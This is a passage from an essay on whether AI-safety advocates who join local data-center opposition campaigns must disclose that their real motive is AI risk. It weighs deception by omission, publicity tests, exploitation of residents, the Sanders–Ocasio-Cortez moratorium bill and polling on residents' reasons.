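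The evidence is thin because Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference between them. But even in the first round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A speaker can apparently discuss data centers and then catastrophic risk without losing the audience.

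*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a larger set of experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. So a resident who mentions AI risk probably won't make the neighbors less worried about their bills.

#### The missing experiment

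These studies compare messages, and none appears to test how neighbors would react to a speaker who discloses a second motive, which is what the resident needs to know. In a useful experiment, everyone would hear the same speech about electricity bills, and half the listeners would also hear, "I should say that I'm mainly here because AI frightens me." The researchers could then compare how many people in each group signed the petition and how many believed the figures.

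It is hard to guess how listeners would react if a speaker admitted to being motivated by AI risk. Some might decide that the speaker is a crank, while others might trust the speaker's figures more because the admission was awkward. Sanders's remarks on existential risk reportedly alienated parts of the labor left, which suggests that disclosure can lose some support. So does a reply to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* from a reader who would never join a movement focused only on extinction, but would join one that cared about visible harms. The county campaign would still care about visible harms, though, if one member said they were afraid of AI.

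The downside of stating the AI-risk motive probably also depends on what the neighbors already think. Masley points to a Heatmap poll in which very few people who wrote their own reasons for opposing data centers mentioned anything like AI safety. Some advocates reply that the anger is partly about AI itself, including lost jobs and the power of technology companies, and that people fight data centers because a zoning board is one of the few places where they have any influence. If these advocates are right, residents who mention AI will sound less strange than they fear.

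For now, the evidence supports advising advocates not to open with extinction. It doesn't show that they should never bring it up.

### Whether silence is acceptable because it isn't a lie

Keeping quiet about a motive is usually not a lie, but it can still deceive. Under the earlier test, silence is deceptive if it would stop helping the campaign once the neighbors guessed the truth. Whether the silence is deceptive therefore depends on why disclosing the AI-risk motive would weaken the campaign.

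Perhaps mentioning the AI-risk motive would only waste time. The resident has three minutes at the hearing, the board can't consider extinction, and talk of it would bore people who came about their bills. In that case, leaving the motive out would work just as well even if everyone in the room knew it. The message experiments mostly support this explanation, since they show that people find extinction less compelling than other subjects.

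If the neighbors would trust the resident less after learning the motive, then the silence works because they are mistaken about whom they are dealing with. The more the truth would damage the resident's standing, the more likely it is that the silence deceives them. So an advocate can't easily claim both that disclosure would be a disaster and that the omission is trivial.

A good answer to this is that people sometimes lose trust for bad reasons. Suppose the resident is an atheist in a religious county and lets the neighbors assume otherwise, because they wouldn't listen to an atheist about electricity bills. The resident is also relying on the neighbors' mistake, but few people would say the resident has to correct it. An advocate might feel the same about not mentioning AI risk, since many people regard fear of extinction as ridiculous.

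Unlike the resident's atheism, fear of AI is the reason the resident wants the data center stopped. How much the neighbors need to know depends on what the resident does for them. The motive hardly matters if the resident only signs a fairly worded petition. It matters a great deal if the neighbors choose the resident to negotiate with the company, because they would want a negotiator who might accept quieter fans and a lower electricity rate. Silence is easiest to defend for people with small roles, whose silence also helps the campaign least.

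It is much harder to show that advocates ought to keep quiet, because that would require evidence that disclosure seriously damages campaigns that seriously reduce the risk. Nobody appears to have measured the damage, and the delay the campaigns directly cause is tiny. A duty to keep quiet would also be hard to carry out honestly. If a neighbor asked why a resident had joined the campaign, "I'd rather not go into it" would arouse suspicion, so a resident determined to protect the campaign would be tempted to give a misleading answer. The duty would therefore push people toward something close to lying, even though the argument for silence began with the claim that silence isn't lying.

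Masley rejects the argument for a different reason. He thinks people with alarming beliefs about the future need to be especially honest if they want others to take them seriously.

### A clause that voters might not notice

In June 2026, an advocate on a forum popular with people in AI safety proposed allying with data center opponents, a more active approach than silence. The advocate was campaigning for Alex Bores in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan, but doubted that one new member could do much. Data center opponents had far more energy, so the advocate preferred joining them to praising data centers while trying to sell the opponents on technical regulation. The advocate didn't think a moratorium was good policy, but would put up with parts of one in exchange for some influence over its terms.

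In the proposal's imaginary example, an advocate's relative on a county commission is drafting a data center ban, and the advocate asks for an extra clause forbidding AI companies to release untested models in the county. The relative objects that this is a matter for the state, but the advocate wants the companies to have to fight the clause because the fight would get people thinking about what an untested model is. The proposal also suggests adding a clause about frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, to statewide ballot measures. Even a measure that failed would put the idea in front of many voters. Most of them might not know about the clause or think about it, but the advocate considers this acceptable as long as the clause has the same general aim as the ban.

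Much of this is done openly, since the advocate tells the commissioner what the clause would do and anyone can read it in the published text. Trading support is also normal in politics. A legislator may vote for a colleague's bridge in return for a vote for a school, and neither has to pretend to like the other's project. The deal with the commissioner is honest if the commissioner knows it is a deal, but less honest if the advocate lets the commissioner think the advocate believes in the ban.

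A clause printed in a ballot measure isn't secret, and people often vote for measures they haven't read closely. But a drafter who is content for voters to overlook the clause is acting covertly and taking advantage of their inattention. The fact that the clause and the data center ban would both restrict AI doesn't excuse this much. Somebody might vote against data centers because of the noise, yet use AI at work every day and not want to restrict which models companies may release. California's constitution bars ballot initiatives that cover more than one subject, partly to protect voters from this kind of surprise.

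The proposal also works against itself. A clause can't get people thinking about untested models if it passes because nobody saw it.

In the county example, the resident could use only the open half of the idea. Once the line about wells was gone from the petition, they could ask the organizer to add a sentence calling for independent tests of advanced AI, then point it out to everyone about to sign. Some neighbors would probably ask why it was there, and a few might refuse to sign. The resident would then know how many signatures the petition loses by mentioning AI, which none of the message experiments measured.

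## The case for stating the AI-risk motive openly

An advocate can say only true things about data centers without disclosing that their motive is AI risk. Much of the writing in favor of candor is about not spreading false claims, and it is less clear how much of it applies to silence. Masley makes the fullest argument for candor. His readers kept asking why someone afraid of AI didn't just go along with the campaigns.

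### Masley's argument for honesty

AI safety advocates ask people to believe that machines may soon outthink humanity and perhaps kill everyone. Neighbors can't check that, but they can check what advocates say about local wells. Masley thinks anyone making extreme claims must therefore be unusually reliable on simple ones. He also thinks listeners are right to be wary, because believers often treat an extreme belief as permission to break ordinary rules. An advocate who fudges water figures to save the world confirms that suspicion. Listeners may also conclude that someone so ready to mislead them about water has stopped considering objections about AI.

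Masley argues against emotional tricks by imagining someone in the 1930s who hears that physicists have discovered the neutron and works out that nuclear weapons could arrive within a few decades. That person could use emotional tricks to make everyone accept one exact theory of how the weapons will be dangerous. But people with rival theories would have equally good reasons to promote them, and would respond with tricks of their own. The public would split into camps that no longer talked to each other and were too attached to their theories to adjust when the weapons appeared. Masley fears the same could happen with AI, where he doubts that anyone, himself included, knows enough to be sure. He wants at least one group to be known for refusing to use such tricks. His worry is reasonable, though one group's restraint may not achieve much when, as he complains, plenty of others in the data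 center debate already use bad statistics.

Masley also thinks false water statistics would attract people who don't check things, and that too many of them would harm AI safety, which depends on careful judgment about very uncertain questions. This argument is weak because he offers no evidence about who joins. He also says a misleading headline about a data center could fool any intelligent person in a hurry, in which case believing the claim about wells is little evidence of careless thinking. The argument is stronger for people who keep repeating the claim after seeing the figures.

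Masley also worries that environmental myths teach people that AI is useless. He compares the energy used by one chatbot prompt to that of ten Google searches, which is very little. Someone who sees this as a shocking waste will find it hard to believe that the prompt does anything powerful. His evidence is mostly the people he kept meeting who refused to try chatbots because they were "so bad for the environment." They never saw how fast the models were improving, which he considers the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously.

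#### How much of this applies to silence

All of these arguments are against making false claims. A resident who tells the truth about electricity bills and never mentions AI doesn't spread bad figures or give anyone a reason to think AI is useless.

The argument about reliability partly applies to residents who keep quiet about their motive. Why someone joined a campaign is also a simple matter, and a neighbor who later learns the reason may wonder what else the resident has left out. The argument about recruits also applies, but in a different form. A resident who never mentions AI risk attracts nobody to AI safety, careless or otherwise, and neighbors who joined over their bills will leave the campaign once the bills are settled.

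In the essay, Masley wants advocates to talk to data center opponents as they would to intelligent friends who have one question wrong, and he thinks respect often means telling people clearly what one believes. By that standard, the resident should mention AI risk as a motive as well as avoid saying anything false about wells, because friends would expect to hear it.

Masley also recalls a panelist who asked whether effective altruists were just "hopping on the AI bandwagon". The question hurt because Masley had been worried about AI since 2016 and had put up with a lot of scorn for it. An advocate who had talked only about electricity bills for a year would find the question hard to answer.

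### Whether the silence could survive being public

The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a test for lies that people can also apply to silence. Stein adapts it for counselors in *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, asking them to look for a truthful alternative, weigh the moral arguments for and against lying, and consider how the public would react if it knew what they had done and why.

The resident could truthfully say one sentence about AI instead. That would probably rule out a lie, because the test allows lies only as a last resort. Silence needs less justification, so whether it is acceptable depends more on how people would react to it. Few readers would mind if an AI safety group printed this policy in the county newspaper, "Our members won't bring up AI at zoning hearings, because the board can't consider it." They would mind a great deal if the group printed, "Our members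 won't tell you about AI, because you'd trust them less if you knew."

Kant had an earlier version of the publicity test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it applies to a person's maxim, the general rule they are acting on, not their actual motives. A rule that allows secrecy can therefore pass. With a secret ballot, for example, everyone knows and approves of the rule, but nobody finds out how a neighbor voted. The resident can likewise pass Kant's test without announcing a motive, as long as the neighbors would accept the resident's rule about announcing motives.

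The problem is that the resident chooses how to word the rule, and "I keep my politics to myself" would pass almost anywhere. An honest wording has to include the reason for keeping quiet, and whether that version passes depends on which of the two newspaper notices is closer to the truth.

#### Acting as if everyone knew

An AI safety researcher has suggested a more demanding test for people who judge actions by their consequences. They should add up the consequences as usual, but pretend that choosing an action makes everyone know they are the kind of person who chooses it. In the county example, the resident would imagine that the neighbors had known from the start that this person hides their main reason when that is useful. The neighbors might still have asked the resident to sign and speak. If they would have asked somebody else, the resident has to count the lost invitation against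 staying silent, even if nobody ever finds out.

The researcher argues that an omission the neighbors are unlikely to notice can do as much expected damage to trust as one they are more likely to notice. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing the first and a 50% chance of noticing the second. If they do discover the first, they may react about ten times as strongly, which would make the expected damage the same, since 5% of ten equals 50% of one. The factor of ten is a guess, but people do seem to take a betrayal more seriously when the other person was confident of never being caught, partly because they so rarely learn how people behave when they expect to get away with something.

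The test is less strict than it sounds. The researcher admits to being willing to lie when even refusing to answer a question would give too much away. "What got you into this?" could be such a question. But the resident would then have to imagine the neighbors knowing that the resident lies in answer to such questions, and few campaigns would want that person at their meetings.

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises another difficulty, which is that people find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation. If the resident mentions AI only because a calculation showed that openness is the better strategy, the neighbors might reasonably wonder what the resident will do when the calculation comes out differently. The same complaint partly applies to Masley's essay, since much of it is about how honesty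 helps AI safety.

### Candor among AI safety advocates

In their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused fellow AI safety advocates of hiding what they think. Some readers protested that leaving things out isn't lying, and Alfour answered them in *on lies and liars*. His standard is strict but allows exceptions, such as lying to a murderer who is looking for one's friend, or a famous person hiding that they are gay from a public that has no right to know. But he wants very high standards when the subject is human extinction.

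His reason is that candor helps others be candid. If everyone who feared AI said so in public, the fear would be common knowledge, and admitting it would be less awkward. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agrees that people who hold back make honesty harder for others, but finds the talk of lying and cowardice not quite right. OliviaJ has also become more sympathetic to people who work with government since moving to Washington.

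The effect could easily happen in a county hall. If the resident keeps quiet about AI for fear of being laughed at, and two others in the room do the same, each will go home thinking no one else there shares the worry.

Alfour is especially suspicious of people who share their beliefs in private but hide them in public. Each private listener feels trusted, while everyone else hears a different version. An advocate who tells donors that a campaign will slow AI, but tells neighbors only that it will protect them from higher electricity bills, fits this description well.

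#### Soares on watered-down reasons

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. In 2025 he argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that hiding the real reason often fails because people notice when a stated reason doesn't fit.

Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to protect established technology companies from competition. He thought the request looked "fishy" because nobody who expected everyone to die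 would ask for an annual report. He concedes that he and the drafter could each fit the evidence to what they already believed.

A resident who spends six months of evenings fighting a small rise in electricity bills could look fishy in the same way.

Soares's evidence that bluntness works is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there wasn't time. Soares acknowledges that few of the famous strangers they wrote to replied, that most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book privately wouldn't endorse it publicly. The praise shows that some well-connected people will take a blunt argument about extinction seriously after reading a book about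 it, but not how people who live near data centers and haven't read the book would respond.

Soares also advises people to speak as though the danger were obvious. Another writer in the same community objects that this is generally a mistake when the audience doesn't find the danger obvious. That objection seems right for the county. A neighbor who says "AI frightens me, and I know that may sound odd" is as candid as one who says "AI will obviously kill us all", and is much easier to listen to.

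### Objections to openness

Campaigns that are open about the motive may win less often, since messages about extinction did badly in the experiments. But blocking one data center barely slows AI, and it does little else for safety if nobody learns about AI from the campaign.

Another objection is that nobody owes their neighbors a full list of motives. That is true, but openness doesn't require one. The resident may also dislike the landowner, enjoy the meetings or hope to run for office, but the neighbors only need to know the reasons that would change how the resident acts. Fear of AI is one, because it would keep the resident opposed even after the company had dealt with everyone else's complaints.

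Organizers who regard talk of extinction as industry hype also have good reason to keep AI risk off their leaflets, and they might prefer that a resident worried about it not take part in the campaign. They can make that choice only if they know the resident's motive, so a resident who keeps quiet to spare them embarrassment takes the decision away from them.

Some groups that distrust AI companies still accept their warnings about the technology. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, for example, campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies spoke of the dangers of their own technology and called for a pause. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, responded that nobody can trust these billionaires, but that people should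 believe them about the danger and demand strict regulation.

### How open the Sanders bill is

The moratorium bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25, 2026, addresses both AI risk and the usual complaints about data centers. Its sponsors cite both, but critics still doubt their reasons.

The draft on the U.S. Senate website opens its findings with ten entries under the heading of "catastrophic consequences". Six are about machines taking people's jobs. Only one gives a probability of extinction, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. The last is about the size and electricity use of a data center that Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, but the findings don't mention water. The findings then list calls for regulation or a pause, including a 2023 open letter from more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers and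 a later appeal to prohibit superintelligence, AI that is smarter than any human.

The rest of the bill is more about the data centers themselves. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from displacement, and preventing new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Affected communities would get a veto, and new sites would have to create union jobs and do without subsidies. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on eleven subjects, including each site's water use, noise and wages, but not the AI models the site trains or runs.

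Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, calls this a "policy grab bag" in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She believes Sanders sincerely fears AI but complains that he doesn't lead with that fear. She cites his February 23 statement, which begins with land, water and electricity costs, moves on to lost jobs, and only then reports experts' fears that AI could escape human control.

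A commenter at Asterisk replied that Purser had used an old statement, and that the announcement of the bill a month later begins differently. Purser answered that she had chosen the February statement on purpose because it was how Sanders presented his case to the public. But the announcement was also addressed to the public. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, gives the bill's purpose in its first sentence as ensuring "the safety of humanity". Electricity prices come much later in the list of demands, although Ocasio-Cortez's remarks start with surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills. Sanders's op-ed *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* again puts electric bills and water ahead of the risk to human survival.

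Purser is therefore right about February but wrong about March. The order of the reasons also matters less than she suggests. Sanders issued the February statement in response to a moratorium in Denver, so it was natural to begin with the reasons local officials had given. He raised loss of control in the fourth paragraph, where anyone who read that far would see it. These texts don't make clear which reason matters most to him. By September he had given a stronger hint. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he was proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and citing the companies' own admissions that they were losing control.

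#### The charge that the reasons came second

Omaar makes a harsher accusation in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors wider use of AI. Omaar says the sponsors started with the moratorium and then collected enough different fears to build support for it. Omaar argues that anyone who really cared about AI safety would ask for model testing and transparency, while someone worried about electricity bills would change the rules on who pays for what. Omaar also finds it odd that Sanders calls technology billionaires untrustworthy and then relies on their warnings.

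Sanders did call for a moratorium months before the bill appeared, but that doesn't show when he began to worry about AI. The argument about remedies also leaves out the bill's terms, which would keep the halt in place until Congress required government review of AI products and stopped data centers from raising utility bills. Those conditions are close to the remedies that Omaar recommends. The halt is meant to put pressure on Congress. Purser thinks that's a bad way to get AI regulation, and she may be right, but people can sincerely propose a bad plan. Omaar's description better fits the condition about union jobs, because that condition has no obvious connection with catastrophe.

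People often believe an admission from someone they distrust, because it seems to go against that person's interests. A billionaire chief executive who calls the company's product dangerous appears to be making such an admission. People lose that reason to believe it if the warning is a kind of advertising, as some critics suspect, but Hinton's warning doesn't depend on any company's sales.

Another reader at Asterisk defended the bill as coalition building. People worried about electricity prices may listen to a warning about AI from someone who also takes that worry seriously. The reader compared this to the campaign to build more housing, which includes free marketers, developers, young renters and some socialists, several of whom strongly dislike each other.

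The resident in the county example could also face Omaar's charge. If they argue about bills in May and noise in June, the company's lawyer can say that they decided to oppose the project first and looked for reasons afterwards. The resident could reply, "I'd oppose this anyway because of AI, but the bills are a good reason too." They would be admitting that the lawyer is partly right, but the board could still judge the argument about bills by its figures.

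#### An open advocate who doesn't fear extinction

Other critics of AI have been open about using data centers for another purpose. In *the data center bankshot*, Karpf tells readers that AI isn't primarily a zoning issue and that energy use wouldn't make the top ten of his worries about it. He supports local campaigns because he thinks AI companies depend on investors' belief that the future is arriving fast. He expects delays to weaken that belief, burst what he considers a financial bubble, and leave the people who run the companies with less power.

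The article makes Karpf's motive clear, but if he spoke about power lines at a county hearing, most of the people there wouldn't have read it. Publishing a motive is a good start, but the neighbors still have to come across it.

### Food & Water Watch's turn to advanced AI

In March 2026, Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* argued mainly from climate, energy and water, but also warned of lost jobs, social instability and corporate consolidation. By September the group was asking supporters to sign a petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that mentions data centers only in passing. It opens with the claim that top AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The attached letter to Congress attributes that figure to one researcher at Anthropic, though Hinton's estimate is similar.

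The petition supports a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. On November 13, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) urged political leaders to take control and warned that companies such as Anthropic threaten the economy, democracy and the planet. Food & Water Watch filed the article under data centers.

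The group seems to have publicly added a reason to its case over about six months, and there is no sign that it was concealing a fear of extinction in March.

Food & Water Watch published one of the least believable projections of data centers' water use, and still came to treat AI as dangerously powerful. This is some evidence against Masley's worry that environmental myths make people dismiss AI as useless. But Food & Water Watch is only one organization, and many people who share its water figures may still think chatbots are a fad.

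By September, Food & Water Watch was asking Congress to ban superintelligence. That is awkward for advocates who assume that environmental groups would recoil from any mention of extinction, including anyone who hid that fear from the group in March.

### Whom to tell, and when

An honest advocate will at least disclose the AI-risk motive when asked, but most neighbors won't think to ask, and those who do probably suspect something already.

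The resident should disclose the AI-risk motive to the other campaigners first, before being asked and before taking on any role. They rely on the resident more than anyone else does, and a private conversation can't lose any votes at the hearing. It also lets the organizer decide whether the resident should speak, hand out leaflets or not take part.

A resident needs only part of a sentence to mention their concern about AI risk to a county board that can't consider it, but should make the whole argument to a state legislator, who can act on it. If the resident raises AI risk with a board member in private, they should also raise it at the public meeting, where the landowner and the company can respond.

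The public has the weakest claim to know that a resident is motivated by AI risk, at least while the resident is one name among hundreds. Its claim is stronger if the resident becomes the campaign's spokesperson or writes to the newspaper. An AI safety group should put its name and purpose on anything it pays for, since people reading a leaflet can't ask who produced it or why.

| Audience | Unprompted | Only when asked |
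|---|---|---|
| Other campaigners | "Before you give me a job, you should know I'm mostly here because of AI. I don't think the wells are in danger, but I do think our bills will go up." | "AI, mostly. It doesn't have to go in the leaflet." |
| County board | "My main worry is AI, which you can't rule on, so I'll use my three minutes on electricity rates." | "Yes, I'd be against it even if our bills stayed the same." |
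| State legislator | "I want a pause on these buildings, but what I want most is independent testing of the AI models." | "No, the electricity isn't my main concern." |
| Newspaper readers | "The writer also campaigns for limits on advanced AI," printed below a letter | "I'm scared of where AI is going. Most people here came for other reasons." |

In these sentences, the speaker only states their position and doesn't try to prove that AI is dangerous. Anyone who wants the argument can ask for it.

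The organizer may hear all this and still ask the resident to leave AI out of the speech to the board. The resident can agree if the speech stays truthful and doesn't suggest that they came because of bills. But if a board member asks why they came, the resident has to say it was AI, and should warn the organizer of that beforehand.

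## Whether joining for other reasons exploits local residents

An advocate who never lies and answers every question can still face the complaint that they are using local residents. Someone who wants to slow AI may see people worried about their wells and bills as little more than a means to that end.

The complaint is weaker against the resident in the county example, who drinks the same water and pays the same electricity rates as everyone else. Suppose instead that an AI safety advocate comes from another state to help. The advocate knows how zoning boards work, finds the campaign a groundwater expert and charges nothing.

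### Unfair advantage and mere means

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), treats exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argues that this can happen even when the victim agrees and benefits. In an English case from 1903, a ship was dragging its anchor toward another vessel, and the master of a tug refused to throw a rope for less than £1,000. The ship's master agreed, and was better off paying than drifting. A court still cut the fee to £200, because the tug's master had used the danger to extract an outrageous price.

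Wertheimer usually measures a fair price by what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's desperation or ignorance. A campaign has no market price, but we can ask what residents would have accepted if several capable volunteers had offered to help and the residents had known why each had come. Residents in most counties would probably still take the unpaid expert who fears AI. They would get professional help, and the advocate would get some influence over the campaign and a few more names for a mailing list. If residents would have accepted those terms with full information, the advocate isn't exploiting them by helping for other reasons. But they might have added a condition, such as keeping this volunteer out of any talks with the company.

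An advocate can exploit residents even without a financial motive. A charity that pressures a confused widow into donating exploits her even if all the money goes to famine relief.

Immanuel Kant's objection is about respect more than fairness. He held that people must never treat others merely as a means. The word "merely" allows for ordinary dealings such as buying bread from a baker, who knows what the customer wants and can refuse. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money with a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender can't agree to what is really happening without knowing about it. Later philosophers, including Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, built on this and asked whether the other person has a real chance to consent.

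An advocate who doesn't care about the county's electricity rates but gives the campaign honest and useful help hasn't wronged anyone. Some people think the indifference is itself wrong, and that such an advocate is already using the residents. Derek Parfit's example of a gangster is a good answer to this. The gangster regards the person who sells him coffee as he would a vending machine, and would rob him if it were worth the trouble, but he doesn't wrong the seller when he pays for the coffee.

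The gangster is worrying because of what he would do if robbery were profitable. The advocate faces no such test while the advocate and the residents both want the project stopped, but a good offer from the company would be one.

### When the company makes an offer

In this version of the county example, the company comes back to the residents with three promises. It will use dry cooling, which blows outside air over the equipment's coils and needs almost no water, though it takes more power and the fans can be loud. It will ask state regulators for a separate electricity tariff so it pays for its own lines and substations. It will also put $2 million a year into a community fund, or $50 for each of the county's 40,000 people.

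Most of the campaign's members are ready to settle. The advocate isn't, because no cooling system changes what the chips inside will do.

Polls suggest that many residents would settle. For the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the firm Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters about a proposed data center that had to disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. On those terms, 58% would let it go ahead, 24% would stop it and 18% weren't sure. ARI campaigns for rules on AI, and its wording sometimes favors rules over bans. For example, another question offered a choice between "clear rules" that allow "responsible data centers" and a halt to all new construction, and 57% of voters chose the rules and 23% chose the halt.

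The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 adults and asked those who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate, paid to every resident, would get them to say they did. The median answer was $10,000. About 22% of those asked, or roughly 18% of everyone surveyed, would accept only more than $1 million. The offer was hypothetical, and people who expect to bargain have a reason to start high. At the median price, the company in the county example would owe $400 million, so its $50 a person might not win over many people without the other two promises.

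Both polls also found that a sizable minority would refuse the offer. An advocate who wants to refuse it therefore isn't necessarily opposing the whole county, and may openly side with the residents who agree.

#### What the advocate may advise

Suppose the campaign meets to discuss the offer and somebody asks the advocate, "Should we take it?" The advocate says, "Turn it down. They'll come back with something better."

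An advocate who tells residents to reject a company's proposed fund and hold out for more might be giving excellent advice, since companies do improve their offers. But nobody at the meeting can check the prediction, so residents have to rely on the advocate's judgment and assume that the advocate wants what they want. If the company walks away instead, the residents lose the fund and the advocate gets the outcome they came for. The same advice from a farmer who would also lose the money is much better evidence that holding out will work.

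This is why an undisclosed motive matters more in advice about when to stop bargaining than anywhere else in the campaign. Such advice is worth little to neighbors who don't know what the adviser wants, whereas the accuracy of a figure about electricity bills doesn't depend on who gives it. Staying silent about the motive also counts as deception under the earlier test, since the advice would lose most of its force if the neighbors guessed the motive.

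Once advocates have disclosed their real reason for opposing the data center, they can still advise residents on the company's offer. They can point out that the promise about the tariff is worth nothing until state regulators approve it, and that the fund should be in a contract that binds anyone who later buys the site. They can even argue that residents should refuse the offer because of AI: "I'd turn this down, but I'd turn down any offer, so don't go by me." But they must not stress the offer's flaws while keeping quiet about its merits, or suggest demands because they expect the company to reject them.

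Better still, the advocate could stay off the negotiating team and not vote. Lawyers face a similar problem, and American rules of professional conduct let the client decide whether to settle a civil case, even if the lawyer strongly disagrees.

In *Serving Two Masters* (1976), Derrick Bell, a law professor who had worked on school desegregation cases, argued that civil rights lawyers committed to integration kept pressing for racially balanced schools after many of the Black parents they represented had come to care more about the quality of the teaching. In Atlanta in 1973, the local NAACP branch accepted a plan with little busing in return for Black leadership of the school system. The national organization opposed the deal and disciplined the branch.

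Everyone knew that the lawyers Bell described wanted integration, so parents who disagreed with them knew what the disagreement was about. Residents don't know this when an AI safety advocate stays silent about their reasons for joining.

#### What the residents lose if the project goes elsewhere

If the residents refuse and the company leaves, they lose the fund, the tax revenue and whatever jobs the site would have brought. The tax revenue can be large, as it is in Loudoun County, but data centers usually provide few jobs once construction is over. The Nation (2025) gives the example of a Microsoft data center in Illinois that created 20 lasting jobs and received $38 million in tax exemptions, or $1.9 million for each job. A county that turns down a deal like that may not lose much.

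Residents may also undervalue what they would lose if the data center were blocked. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, about 59% said higher energy or water prices would be on their minds if someone proposed a data center nearby. Only about 27% mentioned jobs, and about the same share mentioned tax revenue. An honest adviser would bring up the tax revenue, particularly if nobody else had.

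If the company builds in the next county, on the same grid, the residents who refused may still face higher bills, without the separate tariff or the fund. In a New York Times essay quoted in CleanTechnica's *We May Be Looking At The Debate About AI & Data Centers*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni predicts that another community, "probably a poorer and more desperate one", will let the data center in. That community may have less power to demand dry cooling.

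An advocate could reply that the residents also gain from slowing AI, since a catastrophe would kill them too. That is right in principle, and it is why someone who fears AI can in good conscience urge residents to refuse a data center. But if the company builds elsewhere, the residents will have given up $2 million a year for almost no delay. They might decide to do so anyway, as a protest, but the advocate shouldn't make that decision for them by keeping quiet about how little delay they would get.

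### Whether water stands in for fear of AI

All this assumes that residents mean what they say about water and bills, and some writers think they don't, or not entirely. If complaints about wells really express dread of AI, dry cooling won't satisfy anyone for long, and an advocate who talks openly about AI helps the residents by naming what actually troubles them.

Like some advocates, Mastroianni thinks the anger is partly about AI itself. He calls the dispute over data centers "really a battle over what role AI should play in our lives." But he worries about people who let chatbots write for them or treat chatbots as friends, and he doesn't suggest that the crowds at zoning meetings are secretly afraid of extinction.

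Masley disagrees. He admits that he would love the backlash to be about his own fear of AI, which makes him suspicious of the idea. He began with a Heatmap poll showing how quickly opposition had grown, but his evidence about people's reasons comes from Gallup and Fox News.

#### What people say when asked why

In its main question, Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose building a data center in their area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." In a separate web survey in April, it asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher utility bills.

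Gallup found that 14% of opponents expressed negative views of AI and 13% raised specific concerns about it. Some may have done both, so Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI at all. At least 73% didn't, though the question was open-ended. In a July Fox News poll, most opponents also chose the immediate effects of the buildings as their "primary reason".

People answer differently when a survey suggests AI as a reason. The National Security Institute asked people how far each of five factors, including "AI development", had influenced their judgment. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said that all five had. People can easily agree that something influenced them once a survey mentions it, so this probably overstates how much they think about AI. Gallup's open question probably understates it, because people tend to write down whatever comes to mind first. In the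 institute's open question, opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment".

#### Looking for motives people don't state

Asking people for their reasons can't settle whether they have others that they don't recognize. A few studies try to get at this indirectly.

The best evidence for Masley comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). As local opposition rose, the share of people who expected AI to affect the country badly barely changed, from 42% to 39%. People who never used AI were far more likely than heavy users to expect a bad effect (54% to 29%), but the two groups opposed local data centers almost equally (64% and 60%). If data centers were mainly a substitute target for dislike of AI, the gap in opposition should be wider. The steady view of AI is weaker evidence, because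 people who already disliked AI may have learned that they could fight it at a zoning board.

Another part of the University of Virginia's work supports the other side. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. They concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but treated judging a data center as judging the AI industry. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a survey described by Harvard's Salata Institute, concluded nearly the opposite, that people judge data centers "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby".

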